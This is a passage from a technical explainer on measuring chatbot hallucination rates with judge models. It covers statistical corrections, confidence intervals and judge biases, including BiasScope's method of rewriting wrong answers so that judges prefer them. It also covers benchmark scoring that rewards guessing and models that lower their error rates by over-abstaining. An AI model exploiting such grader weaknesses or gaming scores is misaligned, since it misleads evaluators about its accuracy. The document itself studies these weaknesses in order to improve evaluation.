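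share flagged = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

and in the example

π = (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.70 = 0.05

The correction estimates how many claims are false but can't identify which ones, so someone still has to read the 95 true claims that the detector flagged.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. (They treat a correct reply as the "positive" result, so their sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.) They also show that the raw rate can be too high or too low. For the detector in the example, it is too high when fewer than a third of claims are false and too low when more than a third are.

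In practice, recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a set of claims that people have labelled. A rough 95% interval for the corrected rate is π ± 1.96√V, where

V = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − π)² × s(1 − s) ÷ t + π² × r(1 − r) ÷ w] ÷ (r + s − 1)²

Here f is the share flagged among the n claims in the test, s is the specificity measured on t true claims, and r is the recall measured on w false ones. With 100 true and 100 false labelled claims, the interval around 5% runs from 0% to almost 14%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelling 180 true claims and 20 false ones instead would narrow the interval to between 0% and 12% for the same amount of work. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

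*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction and reports raw and corrected rates side by side. In the study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of criticisms of scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the correction barely changes a raw rate of 20% but lowers a raw rate of 6% to about 3.3%.

### When the correction fails

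At low error rates, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the specificity in the example were 88% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 2.2% instead of 5%. At 86%, it would be slightly below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates were negative, and specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels.

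The correction also fails if the detector is too weak. The formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags at random. The formula is undefined when J is 0, and a small J magnifies every error in the other figures.

The formula can't give a useful estimate when the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a judge model with human reviewers on conversations with deployed agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged no turns, so the corrected rate was zero or less, even though people had confirmed 23 defects. The paper also warns against mixing units. The judge found about 20% of the *patterns* of defect that people had identified, but it may have found a different share of the faulty turns, so that figure is only a rough guide to correcting a rate per turn.

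Comparing two chatbots adds another risk, because the detector may be less accurate on one than on the other. Suppose 5% of each chatbot's claims are false, but the detector's specificity is 90% on the first chatbot's replies and 85% on the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer sentences. The detector would flag 13.5% of the first chatbot's claims and 18.25% of the second's. Correcting both with the first chatbot's figures would give 5% and 11.8%, so the correction would widen the apparent gap between two equally accurate chatbots.

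*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In one set of simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave estimates further from the truth than the uncorrected rates.

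Fiedler got more dependable results from PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the detector only to adjust them:

estimate = share of labelled claims that are false + λ × (share flagged in the whole test − share flagged among labelled claims)

The weight λ is chosen to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. If people find that 6% of a labelled sample is false, the detector flags 15% of that sample and 13.5% of the whole test, and λ is 0.3, the estimate is 0.06 + 0.3 × (0.135 − 0.15), or about 5.6%. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased if the labelled claims differ from those in the test, for example by being harder. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works despite such a difference, provided that the detector's verdicts depend only on whether a claim is true. Fiedler's biology results show that this condition may not hold. Labelling a random sample of each chatbot's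 own claims avoids both problems but costs more.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. For informational bias, the corrected figure therefore estimates how a particular panel would have labeled every reply.

### Judge models that prefer impressive answers

Some of a judge model's mistakes lean consistently in one direction. BiasScope, a method that Lai and colleagues introduced in February 2026, searches for such tendencies automatically. (This is a different team from the one behind PoliFrameQA.) It starts with seven known biases, including a preference for longer answers, and a collection of paired answers in which one is better. It then repeats five steps:

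1. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of the known biases, while trying to preserve its conclusion.
2. The judge chooses between the two answers and gives its reasons.
3. If it chooses the worse answer, a further prompt asks it to explain the choice in more detail, which tends to bring out more faulty reasoning.
4. The teacher model names any bias in the explanation and merges it with similar ones.
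5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in another dataset, JudgeBench, to appeal to the new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each pair has one correct answer and one subtly wrong one, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50%. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

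| Wrong answers rewritten to seem | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 36.7% |
| More elaborate | 46.8% |
| More precise or detailed ("accuracy bias") | 46.4% |
| More educational | 45.7% |
| Longer | 43.5% |

A judge with accuracy bias might prefer a reply that dates the Pluto vote to "24 August 2005" over one that gives only "2006", because the wrong date looks more exact. Across seven open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the biases BiasScope found raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

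The number of biases it found is less informative, because a bias was counted if it raised the error rate by any amount. For example, "moral licensing" was counted for Qwen3-8B after raising the error rate by 0.4 percentage points, which is two or three pairs out of 620.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is a preference for length. On a different dataset, rewriting raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewritten answers to about their original length brought it down to 27.9%. Lai and colleagues take the remaining rise as evidence that length isn't the key factor. But cutting the answers removed most of the rise, which suggests that length matters, though the cut answers may also have looked worse because they had lost their endings.

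They also built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from 1,178 rewritten pairs. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original JudgeBench to 74.7% on the new version, and Doubao-Seed-1.6's rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. Error rates rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points across five models. The team kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had misjudged in both orders, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. But they show that large models share weaknesses that the team first found in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

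BiasScope tests a choice between two answers, whereas most hallucination detectors assess one claim or reply at a time. An evaluator can adapt this test for such detectors by adding details to some claims that don't change whether they are true, then checking whether the detector's verdicts change.

The order of the answers can also affect a detector's accuracy. Luo and colleagues gave models a sound reply and a hallucinated one and asked which was hallucinated. Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, was right 98% of the time when the hallucinated reply came first and 5% when it came second, because it almost always chose the first. GPT-4 was right 91% and 86% of the time in the same two orders. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this fault.

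### Judges from the same company, and judges of dialogue

Lai and colleagues also list self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, as a known bias. This matters because companies often grade their own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their tests of political bias. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* looked for favouritism towards models from the same company and found none. Its judge came from the same company as Claude, one of the four models it assessed. The judge's mistakes lowered the measured rate by 4.1 percentage points for Claude and 3.9 points for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

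This is reassuring only for similar tasks. The judge didn't know which model had produced each title, and a preference for a certain style has little effect on matching a title to a catalogue. A long, open-ended reply contains many more clues about which model wrote it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the net figures. Overall, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but the rate changed by only four points. A test for favouritism should therefore compare recall and specificity for each family of models, and include a judge from another company.

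Model judges vary widely in how well they agree with people when assessing dialogue. GPT-4 Turbo matched human labels closely in the CHARP study, where it sorted replies to questions with known answers, but the judge in *Catching One in Five* missed about four-fifths of the defect patterns in real transactions. Good agreement on a benchmark with known answers doesn't justify trusting the same kind of judge on live conversations.

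### Planted and natural errors

To measure recall, an evaluator needs replies with known errors. Natural errors are the ones that matter to users, but as Qiu and colleagues point out, they are unpredictable and differ from model to model. An evaluator who plants errors, as in HaluCheck, can produce as many examples of each type as needed.

A detector may learn the habits of whoever planted the errors, however. HalluJudge, the detector that Luo and colleagues trained on both kinds, classified 98.3% of replies correctly in the set with planted errors and 79.4% in the set with natural ones. The second figure is worse than it looks, because passing every reply would have scored about 76%. The published averages imply that HalluJudge found only about 18% of the natural errors, while passing nearly 99% of the sound replies. (GPT-4 supplied the labels for the natural errors, so some of them may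 be wrong.)

A detector could also have scored well on the set with planted errors by recognising GPT-4's style. GPT-4 had written all the faulty replies, while the sound ones came from FaithDial, whose replies people had edited. Having the same model plant errors in some replies and make harmless edits to others, with similar instructions, would remove that clue.

The low recall probably explains why HalluJudge's rates in HalluDial's experiment with conversation histories were so far below GPT-4's for similar replies. HalluJudge's rates averaged 6%, which the Rogan-Gladen correction raises to about 28%. This estimate is very rough because J is only 0.17, but it suggests that HalluJudge missed most of the errors.

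A detector trained on one chatbot's natural errors may learn the subjects and phrases that chatbot uses most, then miss a planted error in a sentence that otherwise reads well. Its training data will also contain few examples of rare faults, such as invented citations.

Planted errors are best for finding out which types of error a detector misses, and natural errors for estimating how it will perform in use. Measuring recall on natural errors requires checking some of the claims the detector passed as well as those it flagged. In the example of 1,000 claims, a reviewer might check all 135 flagged claims and a random 200 of the other 865. The flagged claims would include 40 false ones, and the sample should include two or three. Finding two would give an estimated recall of 82%, while finding four would give 70%.

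### Scoring that rewards guessing

How a test scores "I don't know" affects both chatbots and detectors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most popular benchmarks encourage models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Only one of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

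On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, a model that has probability p of being right can expect

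p − L(1 − p)

from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which makes the threshold 80%. Suppose a chatbot is 60% sure that the IAU reclassified Pluto in 2006. It can expect 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 from answering, so it should abstain. At 90% it can expect 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it should answer.

The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while another gets 57 right and 3 wrong and abstains on 40. The first ranks higher if only accuracy counts, but with a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, it scores −50 and the second scores 45.

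Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on SimpleQA with a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

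One objection to this argument, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model could therefore do well when told the penalty for a wrong answer and still guess in ordinary use. Another is that their scoring has no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 2006". A model can also lower its error rate just by refusing more often, so *I-CALM* (2026) asks for a best guess after each abstention. If most of those guesses are right, the model was refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

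russabbott's newsletter post *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI* raises the more basic objection that OpenAI's account seems to confuse producing fluent language with producing valid statements. This objection concerns where hallucinations come from. Kalai and colleagues address that question separately, arguing that training to predict text makes some errors unavoidable, especially about facts that appear only once in the training data. Their argument about scoring doesn't depend on this one, because guessing raises a model's expected score under accuracy-only scoring whatever causes the errors.

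The same arithmetic applies to detectors. HaluCheck gives half a point for "uncertain", following Kalai and colleagues' idea. But when a detector must judge whether a text contains a hallucination, either "yes" or "no" is at least 50% likely to be right. Choosing the likelier answer earns at least half a point on average, so "uncertain" is never the better choice. Credit of 0.8 would reward a detector for answering "uncertain" whenever it was less than 80% sure. Whatever the scoring, publishing the numbers of right, wrong and uncertain verdicts lets readers apply a penalty that suits their use.

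### What an evaluation report should state

The entries on the right describe an imaginary evaluation using the detector from the start of this section.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault and reference | False claims, checked against Wikipedia as of 1 November 2026 |
| Faults outside the test | One-sided omissions and contradictions between turns |
| Chatbot | Product, model version, settings, language and dates of the replies |
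| Detector | Model version, full prompt and threshold for a flag |
| Unit and sample | 1,000 claims from 240 replies, chosen at random |
| Human labels | Two labellers who couldn't see the detector's verdicts; their kappa before discussion |
| Origin of the labelled errors | Natural errors from the same chatbot, with planted errors reported separately |
| Detector's results on labelled claims | 80 of 100 false claims flagged; 90 of 100 true claims passed |
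| Precision at the expected error rate | About 30% if 5% of claims are false |
| Raw and corrected rates | 13.5% flagged; 5% after correction, with a 95% interval of 0% to 14% |
| Comparisons between chatbots | Recall and specificity for each chatbot |
| Checks for judge bias | Added detail, reversed order, and a judge from another company |
| Abstentions and unverifiable claims | Counts of each, and how the score treats them |
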